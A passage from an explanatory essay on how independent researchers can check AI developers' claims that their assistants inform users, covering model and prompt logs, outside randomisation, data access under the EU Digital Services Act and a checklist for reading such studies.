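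Asking the developer for a dated log of every model and prompt is usually more practical than asking it to freeze the assistant during the study, since users may never have the frozen version again. DiResta, in *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This*, also wants companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to news or an executive's decision, and to keep audit trails of its outputs. Because xAI's log turned out to be incomplete, outsiders should check any such log by putting the same 200 questions to the public assistant every day before, during and after the study. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest an undisclosed change, though this check could miss changes that affect only other topics.

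An outside body, such as a university, can randomly choose which accounts lose the assistant, keep a sealed copy of the list and survey both groups itself. The company then couldn't move accounts between groups after seeing who scored well. The company would still control what each group saw, so the outside body should check this with test accounts in both groups.

The academics in the 2020 project had a right to publish, but that didn't stop Meta from influencing which papers came first or presenting them in its own way. Meta did hold back Clegg's statement when the academics objected. A contract could also set a deadline for the main result and bar the company from announcing its interpretation before the paper appears.

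Other researchers can use raw data to find mistakes, provided the data are complete. In Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme, researchers had written several papers before anyone discovered that Meta's dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bagchi and colleagues could question the feed experiment only because they had a separate set of Meta data, and Facebook hadn't updated that dataset since 2022. Conversations with an assistant are also more sensitive than page views, since they may reveal illnesses or debts. Researchers could analyse them on a secure server and compare a sample with records that a few thousand volunteers had kept.

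Outside researchers can run a replication with a browser extension without the company's permission, as Agarwal and Sen showed by hiding Google's AI Overviews. If a small independent experiment agrees with the company's large one on the effects that both can measure, the company's other findings become more believable. Outsiders who collect data without permission take a legal risk, though. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used data collected automatically from X to show a rise in hate speech there.

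### Access through European law

Legislation could make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, and lets approved researchers request data about those risks. These duties extend to a service's design and algorithms, so they appear to cover Grok's replies on X and the AI summaries in Google Search. It is less clear whether they apply to Meta AI in WhatsApp, because the act treats private messaging differently from public platforms.

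Access to data wouldn't be enough to measure the assistant's net effect on users' beliefs. Researchers might obtain records of which answers people saw, but they would still have to survey those people. The right to request data also doesn't oblige a company to withhold its assistant from a random group of users. A risk assessment can describe possible harm to public debate without testing what people believe. Bagchi and colleagues think the law could support independent audits if regulators enforce it properly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that researchers can't independently verify the data platforms supply, so the gaps in Social Science One's dataset could recur.

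### A checklist for reading a developer's claim

The first two questions matter most because a study that fails either can't show that an assistant makes people better informed, however careful the rest is.

- Did the study test what people believed, or only what they clicked, shared or liked?
- What did the comparison group have instead of the assistant, and would users really have had that?
- Do the test claims resemble what users ask about and see, including true claims and breaking news?
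- Did the researchers register the main outcome, sample size and end date before any data existed, and then keep to them?
- Which model and prompts were running on each day, and has anyone outside the company checked?
- Who assigned people to groups, who held the raw data, and who could have blocked publication?
- How many other studies has the company run on the same question, and where are the results?
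- Does the company's announcement claim more than the paper does?
- Has anyone found a similar effect without needing the company's permission?
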